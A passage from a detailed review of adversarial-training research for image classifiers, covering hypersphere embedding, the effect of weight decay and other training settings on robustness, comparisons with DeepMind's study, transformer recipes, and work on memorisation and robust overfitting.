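Accuracy under PGD rose in all seven comparisons, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell in six of them. Neither group had a reason to favour hypersphere embedding, since both were proposing improvements on it. Fakorede and colleagues may not have retrained every model, since several of their CIFAR-10 figures match the original paper exactly. Still, hypersphere embedding improves robustness by about one point at best for PGD-AT, and probably not at all for TRADES on CIFAR-10.

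The embedding may have improved accuracy in tests that don't rely on PGD. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and compression, mean accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.6% for ALP, but by less than half a percentage point for PGD-AT and TRADES. On corrupted ImageNet images, it rose from 28.2% to 30.0%. These corruptions are generated without gradients, so the scale of the logits cannot have inflated the results.

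### Later work with angles

Xu and colleagues suspected that discarding the lengths made it harder for the network to tell classes apart. They kept the ordinary logits and added the angular loss as a separate term with a weight of 0.2. They also used angles to generate the training attacks. Across four training methods and two network sizes on CIFAR-10, these changes raised accuracy under PGD by 1.2 to 3.9 points. Under AutoAttack, the effect ranged from a 1.0-point loss to a 0.9-point gain. TRADES improved on both networks, from 52.35% to 53.22% on a WRN-34-10.

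Fakorede and colleagues kept the normalised layer and added two penalties. The first shrinks the angle between an attacked image's features and the weight vector of its true class, and the second spreads the class weights apart. On CIFAR-10, without either penalty or a margin, the network had 50.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The first penalty raised this to 53.10% but lowered accuracy under PGD-500. Adding the second reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 52.69% but raised PGD-500 accuracy to 63.28%, above the 62.34% measured without either penalty. The full method scored more than eight points above ordinary TRADES under PGD-500 and slightly below it under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it beat TRADES under AutoAttack by 0.7 points.

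More recent studies use angles for other purposes. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) applies ArcFace's margin to features from a network's intermediate layers to detect adversarial inputs. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) derives a guaranteed limit on the angle between the clean and attacked features, which the argument for the centre loss lacked. If the clean features are 30° from their target and an attack can turn them by at most 20°, the attacked features are at most 50° from the target.

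*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) measured the angles in an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Features averaged 67° from their own class's reference vector and 90° from those of other classes, so the cosine for the correct class was only about 0.4. The paper also found that a classifier based on distances is less sensitive to changes in the features, which helps robustness but can make classes harder to separate.

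Angular losses are also still used in non-adversarial settings. *Quality Adaptive Angular Margin Learning for Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) normalises features to reduce the effect of loudness and recording quality, and uses a fixed scale to control how sharp the softmax is. *MARGIN* (2026), on detecting software vulnerabilities, corrects a flaw in ArcFace's margin. With a margin of 0.5 radians, once the features are more than about 151° from the true class, moving them further away raises that class's logit. Subtracting the margin from the cosine, as Pang and colleagues did, avoids this.

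## A study of overlooked training settings

Hypersphere embedding kept an advantage of about one point under AutoAttack. Later in 2020, the same group found that changing one routine numerical setting in training could shift the result by almost six points. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, presented at ICLR 2021, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) retrained standard methods while varying settings that most papers barely mention. Their retuned version of TRADES, a method from 2019, then ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard among models trained without extra data.

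### Twenty-one recipes

The study began with a finding by Rice and colleagues that PGD-AT with early stopping matched TRADES. Early stopping could not fully explain this, because the original TRADES code also stops early, one epoch after it cuts the learning rate. PGD-AT also scored much higher in the experiments of Rice and colleagues than in those of Mądry and colleagues, even without early stopping.

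When Pang and colleagues compared the code, they found three more differences between TRADES and the PGD-AT of Rice and colleagues. The two used different values of weight decay, started their training attacks from different kinds of random noise, and handled batch normalisation differently while generating adversarial examples. The group then collected the settings behind 21 published methods, all for CIFAR-10, from the papers and their code:

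| Setting | Values among the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1×10⁻⁴ (four methods), 2×10⁻⁴ (nine), 5×10⁻⁴ (eight) |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3, usually 0.1 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 30 to 300 |
| Batch size (images per weight update) | 32 to 256, usually 128 |
| Early stopping of training | Two methods |

Researchers usually compared methods on the same network architecture but rarely matched these training settings. When a new loss was tested against a rival's released model, the results therefore often reflected differences in the training scripts as well as the losses. This was also true of the group's own centre-loss paper, which used a weight decay of 1×10⁻⁴, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 50.

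Pang and colleagues trained networks with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, changing one setting at a time. Their default settings followed Rice and colleagues, with batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. They trained for 110 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 105. Most experiments used a small ResNet-18, a WRN-34-10 or both. They tested the networks with PGD-10, restarted five times per image, and in most cases also with AutoAttack.

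### Weight decay

Weight decay discourages large weights. It adds a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, so each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Every weight shrinks slightly before the gradient moves it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5×10⁻⁴, it shrinks by only 0.005% per step, but there are about 39,000 steps before the first learning-rate cut. Over that time, a weight that the gradient never touched would lose 86% of its size, compared with 32% at λ = 1×10⁻⁴. (Momentum, which these experiments also use, makes the shrinkage faster.)

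All three values in the table below were in common use, and the results come from PGD-AT with nothing else changed:

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1×10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 5×10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 1×10⁻⁴ | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
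| WRN-34-20 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 5×10⁻⁴ | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

On the WRN-34-10, accuracy with the highest of the three weight decay values was 7.2 points higher under PGD-10 and 5.8 points higher under AutoAttack than with the lowest. Doubling the network's width at the best weight decay added only about one point under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy hardly changed across the three values, which probably helped the problem go unnoticed, since someone tuning weight decay on ordinary images would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

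Pang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is robust overfitting. Their training curves show that a network with a small weight decay learns faster at first, but its robust test accuracy also starts to fall sooner, before the learning rate drops at epoch 100. To test this explanation, they retrained the networks with the two smaller weight decays and cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting set in. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the network trained with 5×10⁻⁴ but were still less robust, so the timing of overfitting explains only part of the gap.

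The other explanation is about margins, the distances from images to the decision boundary. The researchers mapped the network's predictions on a plane around each of several test images, with one axis along the PGD attack and the other in a random direction. The region of correct predictions was larger with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. This fits the results but doesn't explain much. A network that withstands more attacks within 8/255 must have more images whose boundary lies beyond that distance, so the maps mostly show the same fact again. The paper does not establish why smaller weights should move the boundary farther from the images.

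### The other settings

None of the other settings gave a gain as large as the better weight decay, though a few poor choices cost nearly as much. These are the WRN-34-10 results, each with one change from the default:

| Change | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| Softplus activation instead of ReLU | 86.60% | 56.44% | 52.70% |
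| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode | 87.38% | 56.04% | 51.93% |
| Learning rate raised gradually over 15 epochs | 86.63% | 56.60% | 52.13% |
| Adam optimiser | 81.00% | 52.54% | 46.52% |
| Batches of 512, learning rate 0.1 | 86.29% | 50.17% | Not reported |
| Batches of 512, learning rate 0.4 | 86.47% | 55.49% | Not reported |
| Training attacks stopped early | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |

The last row shows why testing with PGD alone can be misleading. It comes from friendly adversarial training, a 2020 method that stops each training attack soon after it fools the network, so the network trains on weaker adversarial examples. The method raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by only 0.2 points, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points. The same thing happened on the ResNet-18, where clean accuracy rose by three to four points and AutoAttack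 accuracy fell by about two or more.

Moderate label smoothing improved robustness by 0.5 to 1 point, but smoothing can also hide weaknesses from gradient attacks. Pang and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps on a ResNet-18 with two different objectives. When the attack used cross-entropy, a network trained with a smoothing level of 0.4 seemed 0.7 points more robust than one trained without smoothing. When the attack used a margin between logits instead, the smoothed network was 0.1 points less robust. At a smoothing level of 0.2, some of the gain remained under both objectives.

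Batch size matters mainly because the learning rate has to be adjusted to it. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of weight updates per epoch to a quarter, and with the learning rate unchanged, it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by more than six points. Quadrupling the learning rate as well restored most of the lost accuracy. The poor result for Adam is less conclusive, because the researchers tried only one learning rate with it.

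Activation functions are the nonlinear operations between a network's layers. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a sharp corner at zero, while Softplus is a smooth version of it. Softplus helped the ResNet-18 a little more consistently than the wide networks. The results for the other activations are hard to compare because four of them worked badly with the default weight decay, so Pang and colleagues trained those four with a value ten times smaller.

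Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance. In training mode it calculates these statistics from the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses running averages. Adversarial training runs the network many times to generate attacks, and either mode can be used for those runs. Across six architectures, using evaluation mode to generate attacks gave clean accuracy 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than training mode did, and changed AutoAttack accuracy by no more than 0.34 points in either direction.

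Architecture also mattered. A DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack with about a seventh of the WRN-34-10's parameters. Combining the useful settings gave less than the sum of their separate gains. The best WRN-34-10, which used Softplus and mild label smoothing, reached 53.01%.

### Retrained TRADES

To see whether the lesson held beyond PGD-AT, the group retrained TRADES with both common values of weight decay. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255, with batch normalisation in training mode throughout:

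| Network | Method | Weight decay 2×10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5×10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | PGD-AT | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |
| WRN-34-20 | PGD-AT | 49.03% | 53.26% |
| WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 51.18% | 54.22% |

When both methods use the same settings, TRADES beats PGD-AT by one to two points in every comparison. But the original code of Rice and colleagues used a larger weight decay for PGD-AT than the original TRADES code used for TRADES, and with those values PGD-AT leads by 1.3 points on the smaller network and 2.1 on the larger. So the claim that plain PGD-AT had caught up with TRADES depended partly on weight decay. Early stopping still matters, but it did not make the two losses perform equally well.

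The record came from the WRN-34-20 with batch normalisation in evaluation mode, as in the original TRADES code. In this setup, the larger weight decay raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.59% to 54.39% and clean accuracy from 85.48% to 86.43%. The previous best AutoAttack accuracy without extra data was 53.74%, from the group's own hypersphere model.

This gain of 3.8 points is relative to the group's own retraining of TRADES, which may have been a weak baseline. The original TRADES model, a WRN-34-10, scores 53.08% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031, just below 8/255. When Pang and colleagues retrained it with the same weight decay and normalisation mode, they got only 51.85%. Their longer schedule may be responsible, since the original cut the learning rate after 75 epochs and a network with a small weight decay overfits early. With the larger weight decay, five runs averaged 54.28%, which is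 2.4 points better than the retrained baseline but only 1.2 better than the original model. The downloadable model on the group's code page, *Bag of Tricks for AT* (2021), scores 54.64%.

Raising weight decay from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ had a smaller effect on two methods that require much less computation. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.1 points for the single-step FastAT and by 1.4 points for FreeAT, the "free" training that the group had used on ImageNet. Pang and colleagues trained them for only 15 and 24 epochs, which leaves less time for overfitting, so a smaller effect would be expected under the first explanation.

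### Hypersphere embedding against a retuned baseline

The same results include the AutoAttack baseline missing from the hypersphere paper. For the AutoAttack test, Pang and colleagues had trained the hypersphere models with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, so the fair baseline is plain PGD-AT with the same value. The table also shows how large the gain would have looked against weaker baselines.

| Plain PGD-AT baseline | WRN-34-10 | Gain from embedding (53.16%) | WRN-34-20 | Gain from embedding (53.74%) |
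|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 1×10⁻⁴ | 46.43% | 6.7 points | 47.58% | 6.2 points |
| Weight decay 2×10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 4.4 points | 49.03% | 4.7 points |
| Weight decay 5×10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 1.0 point | 53.26% | 0.5 points |
| The same, with Softplus and label smoothing of 0.1 | 53.01% | 0.2 points | 53.66% | 0.1 points |

Hypersphere embedding adds a point or less to a well-tuned baseline, but it would have seemed a major advance over a baseline with the field's most common weight decay, 2×10⁻⁴. Two generic changes that weren't designed for robustness give plain PGD-AT nearly the same result as hypersphere embedding.

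The comparison is still not fully controlled. The hypersphere networks trained for 100 epochs, with learning-rate cuts after 75 and 90, while the baselines trained for 110, with cuts after 100 and 105. The larger hypersphere network also had 1.8 points less clean accuracy than its baseline, so it may have traded accuracy for robustness. Each figure comes from a single model, and five runs of retrained TRADES had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.24 points, depending on the exact ε, so a half-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence. In the independent comparisons by Fakorede and colleagues, adding the embedding to PGD-AT slightly lowered AutoAttack accuracy.

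### Choosing checkpoints with test images

Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and the ℓ∞ threat model, and acknowledged that their conclusions might not apply to other datasets. The only result they repeated with several random seeds was for TRADES on the WRN-34-10. The effect of weight decay on PGD-AT is far too large to be random noise, but the smaller effects of label smoothing and activation functions could be.

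Checkpoint selection is also a weakness. For every network, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. They plotted this accuracy on the test set and described no separate validation images, so they almost certainly used the test set to choose checkpoints. They also based their recommended settings on test accuracy, although they advise others to tune on validation sets.

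Selecting checkpoints with test images probably inflated the figures only slightly. When Rice and colleagues used held-out images instead, the difference was 0.2 points. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) independently followed the group's recipe in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, using a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of the ResNet-18. They tested the last checkpoint, which involves no selection, and PGD-AT reached 48.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.51% in the original study. The short schedule helps limit the effect of checkpoint selection, because training ends ten epochs after the first learning-rate cut, leaving little time for overfitting.

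### DeepMind's parallel study

Within days of the Tsinghua paper, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a larger study of the same kind. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 models. They chose checkpoints by PGD-40 accuracy on 1,024 images kept out of both the training and test sets, a cleaner method than the Tsinghua paper's. They trained their baseline, PGD-AT on a WRN-28-10, ten times and measured 50.80% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.23. Their test combined two attacks from AutoAttack with a third that targets each wrong class, and it gave almost the same figures as AutoAttack on published models.

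The two studies agree that 5×10⁻⁴ is a good weight decay but disagree sharply about the cost of a smaller one:

| Weight decay | Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not tested | 45.74% |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | Not reported | 49.34% |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 46.43% | 50.72% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | Not tested |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 50.80% |
| 1×10⁻³ | Not reported | 50.44% |
| 5×10⁻³ | Not reported | 47.61% |

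Reducing weight decay from 5×10⁻⁴ to 1×10⁻⁴ lowered the score by 5.8 points in the Tsinghua experiments and 0.1 in DeepMind's. Learning-rate timing and checkpoint selection don't explain the difference well, because both groups first cut the learning rate after 100 epochs and kept the best checkpoint. DeepMind used a somewhat smaller network and a different software framework, but neither paper explains the gap. The Tsinghua result is still a serious warning for papers that built on the same public code, but it is not a general estimate of how much weight decay matters.

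Learning-rate schedules had a bigger effect in the DeepMind study. Lowering the rate smoothly along a cosine curve, which is common in ordinary training, gave 47.49%, while cutting it suddenly twice gave 50.80%. Label smoothing showed no clear pattern, and Softplus did not help. Gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little, because Gowal and colleagues usually trained two models per setting and kept the one that did better on validation images, while the baseline is an average of ten models.

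TRADES beat PGD-AT by 1.1 points when both were stopped early, which agrees with the Tsinghua results and contradicts Rice and colleagues' conclusion. Gowal and colleagues found another case where a weak test made the less robust method look better. When they generated training attacks with a margin between logits instead of cross-entropy, accuracy rose from 53.87% to 54.72% under PGD-40 but fell from 50.80% to 48.79% under the stronger test.

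Their most useful addition was weight averaging, which the Tsinghua group had not tested. Alongside the network's weights θ, the trainer keeps a running average θ′ and updates it after every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The averaged network is used for testing. With τ = 0.9975, this raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.31% with almost no extra computation, a larger gain than switching from PGD-AT to TRADES gave. It also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so exactly when training stopped mattered less.

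Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, weight averaging, larger batches and a smooth activation called SiLU. This combination reached 56.86% accuracy under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-20, 2.5 points above the Tsinghua record on the same architecture. A much larger WRN-70-16 reached 57.20%, only 0.3 points higher.

Extra data made a larger difference than any of these settings. Adding 500,000 photographs from a web collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier, raised the WRN-28-10 baseline's average to 58.41%. With the full set of improvements, the WRN-70-16 reached 65.88%. With a set that the researchers collected themselves, accuracy rose from 57.29% with 200,000 images to 59.12% with 500,000, then fell to 58.89% with a million, probably because the later images resembled the CIFAR-10 classes less.

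With the extra data, the best batch size also rose from 512 to 1,024, and the best training length rose from 200 to 400 epochs, with epochs measured by the size of the original dataset. Giving the added photographs 70% of each batch instead of half improved accuracy by another point. Training on generated images in the 2023 record paper also required retuning batch size and label smoothing.

### Transformers and ImageNet

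The later tests on ImageNet support the general warning more than the recipe. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, studied networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. They began with the usual training recipe for a transformer called XCiT-S12 and changed it step by step. All figures are AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 4/255:

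| Recipe | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe for vision transformers | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| Attack budget raised gradually over 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Heavy data augmentation removed | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Weight decay raised from 0.05 to 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Debenedetti and colleagues tried a larger weight decay because of the Tsinghua study, and it raised robust accuracy by three points. Their values are much larger than those for CIFAR-10, but they are for AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay differently. Again, the improvement was barely visible in clean accuracy. Data augmentation, which alters the training images by blending them, cutting out patches or changing their colours, had three times as large an effect.

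Other parts of the CIFAR-10 recipe did not carry over. AdamW had done worst among the optimisers in the Tsinghua tests, yet it is the standard choice for these transformers. Raising the attack budget gradually had made little difference on CIFAR-10, but in a test with a smaller transformer and 100 ImageNet classes it raised accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack from 30.48% to 34.88%. For another architecture, PoolFormer, the larger weight decay made training collapse, so the researchers went back to the usual value.

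In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that changing weight decay or label smoothing around their defaults had no effect on robustness, but starting from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images improved it. For a ConvNeXt-T (a modern convolutional network) with a modified first stage, this raised AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 37.6% to 42.2%. Adding heavy augmentation raised it to 47.5%, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised it further to 49.5%.

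Heavy augmentation lowered Debenedetti and colleagues' results by more than nine points and raised Singh and colleagues' by more than five. The architectures differ, but the initial weights seem to matter most. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random initial weights, training failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues. The same augmentation worked from the first epoch when they started from a pretrained network.

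## Memorising random labels and the cause of robust overfitting

The study of training settings showed that weight decay affects when robust overfitting begins, but did not explain why it happens. Yinpeng Dong, Xu, Pang, Zhu and others looked for the cause in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), presented at ICLR 2022. They first found that a network can learn random labels while under attack. They then argued that robust overfitting comes from memorising labels that are too confident for hard images. Experiments published in 2026 support much of this argument, though several other explanations remain open.

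### Random labels under attack

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can fit a whole training set after its labels have been replaced with random ones. Such a set contains no pattern linking images to labels, so the network has to memorise every image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, give a definition that compares training with and without a single example:

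$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i,y_i)=\Pr_{\text{trained with it}}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{\text{trained without it}}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

With ten classes and random labels, a network trained without a particular image guesses its label correctly 10% of the time, so a perfect fit gives a score of about 0.9. A typical horse photograph with its true label scores near zero, because the network can learn to classify it from the other horse photographs.

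Under attack, the network must give the random label to every allowed version of each image, which requires a much more complicated decision boundary. Dong and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. With true labels, both PGD-AT and TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. With random labels, TRADES still did, but PGD-AT failed to converge. These are the results for TRADES:

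| Labels | Regularisation | Training, clean | Training, PGD-10 | Test, clean | Test, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| True | Augmentation and weight decay | 99.50% | 97.28% | 84.26% | 49.16% |
| Random | None | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
| Random | Weight decay | 99.84% | 99.53% | 10.13% | 0.23% |
| Random | Augmentation and weight decay | 99.25% | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

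In the third row, the network resists PGD on almost every training image but almost no test images, so high robust training accuracy is no evidence of robustness on new images. The researchers concluded that regularisation does not significantly affect the ability to memorise. This holds for clean images, but in the last row, combining random crops and flips with weight decay reduced accuracy on attacked training images by 30 points.

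The difference between the two methods also appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures and under the ℓ2 threat model. PGD-AT did not converge with larger networks, other optimisers or weaker training attacks. It converged at ε = 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above.

### Why PGD-AT fails to converge

The clean-image term of the TRADES loss dominates early training. For about the first 25 epochs on random labels, accuracy on clean training images rose while robust accuracy did not. The network memorised the clean images first and then extended each label to the region around its image, whereas PGD-AT has to do both at once.

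Dong and colleagues proved a theorem about how steady the training gradient is. Let L be the ordinary loss and J the loss on the worst allowed version of an image. Assume that changing the image from x to x′ changes the gradient of L with respect to the weights by at most K times the size of the change. For any two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\|+2\epsilon K$$

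The proof has three steps. At θ₁, the attacked image lies within ε of the clean one, so their gradients differ by at most εK. Moving from θ₁ to θ₂ on the clean image adds the first term on the right. Returning to the attacked image at θ₂ adds another εK.

As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, but 2εK stays the same. After even a tiny weight update, the worst-case image can be in a different part of the allowed region, and the gradient can jump.

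However, the theorem only limits the size of the jump and does not prove that one occurs. The researchers derived a similar bound for TRADES, with a term 2βεK′, but could not compare K′ with K. Their explanation therefore depends on measurements. When they moved a network's initial weights slightly in a random direction, the PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and the clean loss changed more smoothly. PGD-AT's gradients for the same data were also less consistent from one epoch to the next.

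A direct test gave stronger evidence. The researchers trained on a mixture of the two losses,

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(\text{clean image})+\gamma\,L(\text{attacked image})$$

and gradually raised γ from 0 to 1. Training on random labels then converged. By the end, the loss was exactly that of PGD-AT, so the network had been able to fit the labels all along, and the problem was getting there from random initial weights.

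The same problem can occur with true labels, so it can matter in practice. At ε = 64/255, PGD-AT failed to converge on correctly labelled images, while TRADES reached about 50% training accuracy.

### Complexity measures that fail

Researchers often try to predict generalisation from a measure of a network's complexity, expecting simpler networks to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Networks trained on random labels are a useful test of such measures because their robust generalisation gap can be almost 100 percentage points, so a good measure of complexity should be very high for them.

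Dong and colleagues tested four measures of network complexity. Two were based on the size of the weights: the spectral norm, which multiplies together the maximum stretch each layer can apply to its input, and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute weights. The third was the curvature of the loss as the image changes. All three could be lower for a network trained on random labels than for one trained on true labels. The fourth, how flat the loss stays as the weights change, was more reliable. The two norms appear in published theory or methods for robust generalisation, so this result is a problem for that work.

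### One-hot labels for hard images

The true labels that PGD-AT fits are one-hot, giving the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Dong and colleagues argued that some photographs naturally lie near a decision boundary, such as a dog that looks a bit like a cat, and that the network should be less certain about attacked versions of them. A one-hot label is then wrong for the adversarial example, even if the original photograph was labelled correctly.

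They distinguished this from mislabelling in the dataset itself. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) studied that problem and found that adversarial training avoids memorising some wrong labels. But the two problems can overlap. In their appendix, Dong and colleagues show several training images with high loss and note that the labels may be wrong.

They argue that the network first fits the images for which one-hot labels are suitable, then memorises the hard ones after the learning rate drops, which lowers robust test accuracy. As evidence, they reported that robust overfitting did not occur when ε was small, and that the same images were hard for independently trained networks. Kendall's rank coefficient for the adversarial losses of two networks with the same architecture was 0.85, which means that both networks ranked about 92% of image pairs in the same order of difficulty. For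 a WRN-28-10 and a ResNet-18, it was 0.78, or 89% of pairs.

Neither observation establishes the cause. A smaller ε makes one-hot labels more suitable, but it also makes the attack weaker, the gradient steadier and the classification task easier, so most explanations predict less overfitting. The rank coefficient shows that some images are consistently hard, but not that their labels are wrong or that learning them reduces robustness. To test the effect on robustness, researchers would have to remove those images or change their labels.

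### Temporal ensembling

The proposed remedy, temporal ensembling, comes from research on learning with few or unreliable labels. For each training image, the method keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions on the clean version and updates it once per epoch:

$$p_i\leftarrow\eta\,p_i+(1-\eta)\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

Training then penalises predictions on the attacked image that move away from this average:

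$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{x_i'}\Big\{\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big)+w\,\|f_\theta(x_i')-\hat p_i\|^2\Big\}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. The researchers set η = 0.9 and gradually increased w to 30. Suppose the average for a difficult cat picture is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. Cross-entropy alone would push the cat probability towards 1, but with the penalty at full strength the loss is lowest when that probability is about 0.61. For an easy image with an average near 1 for the correct class, the penalty's target is nearly the same as the one-hot label.

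The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, trained for 200 epochs. All the methods build on PGD-AT.

| Method | Clean accuracy, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.82% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | 85.16% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Co-teaching (two networks filter images for each other) | 82.22% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Self-adaptive training (running predictions correct the labels) | 81.86% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
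| Distillation with weight averaging | 85.26% | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.79% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Temporal ensembling raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.8 points at the final checkpoint, but by only 2.9 points at the best one. The smaller figure is the gain for anyone who already stops training early. The baseline used the group's recommended weight decay, so poor tuning doesn't explain this gain. Unlike the gain from hypersphere embedding, it also persists under a strong attack, as the improvement under PGD-10 was only slightly larger, at 3.2 points.

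The researchers chose the best checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, which may have slightly inflated the "best" column but not the final one. In the final column, two older methods did slightly better than temporal ensembling, although Dong and colleagues wrote that their method was more robust than the others. At the best checkpoint, temporal ensembling led by 0.17 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.22 across three runs.

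Temporal ensembling helped TRADES less. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.86% to 49.40% at the best checkpoint and from 46.73% to 48.77% at the final one. On SVHN, however, it rose from 40.36% to 51.45% at the best checkpoint.

In a later comparison, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured a smaller benefit from adding temporal ensembling to PGD-AT. They used a WRN-28-10 and A³, an attack designed to be as reliable as AutoAttack with less computation. Temporal ensembling raised accuracy from 51.80% to 52.84%, while distillation with weight averaging reached 53.49%. The researchers were promoting their own method and had little reason to tune the others carefully, but their results do not support ranking temporal ensembling first.

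### Removing and relabelling hard images

A few months after the Tsinghua paper first appeared, Dong, Liu and Shang, researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft, published a similar theory with better controls in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021). They argued that an attack changes the true probability of each label for an image, while training keeps the original label. If an attack gives each of 100 similar cat pictures a 10% chance of being something else, labelling them all "cat" is equivalent to about ten wrong labels. They proved a lower bound on this noise that, for small ε, grows with ε and shrinks when the original images are less ambiguous.

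To test the idea, they made one fixed set of adversarial examples and trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted at ε = 16/255, but adding Gaussian noise of up to 80/255 instead caused no overfitting. Altering the images was therefore not enough to cause overfitting, while adversarial examples caused it even without being recalculated during training. Gradient instability is therefore unlikely to be the sole cause, since the inner maximum cannot shift when the training set is fixed.

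Dong, Liu and Shang also trained a WRN-28-5 for much longer than usual. After 1,000 epochs, its robust test error began to fall again. Ordinary training can show the same pattern, called double descent, when many labels are wrong.

Another experiment seemed to contradict the hard-image explanation. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) removed training images according to their current adversarial loss. Removing high-loss images just before overfitting began did not prevent it, but removing low-loss images from the start prevented it. They blamed overfitting on images that had become too easy for the attack to be useful.

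Most of the damage came from images whose loss dropped after the learning-rate cut. These could be the hard images that the network had just memorised, since memorising an image makes its loss low. This would reconcile part of the result with the Tsinghua theory, but it does not explain why removing the high-loss images failed to help.

Lee and colleagues instead ranked images by how often the network misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. Removing the hardest images also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, and the gain in robust accuracy began to shrink when more than about 20% of the images were removed.

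They also trained networks on only 10,000 images:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | PGD-AT, clean accuracy | PGD-AT, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

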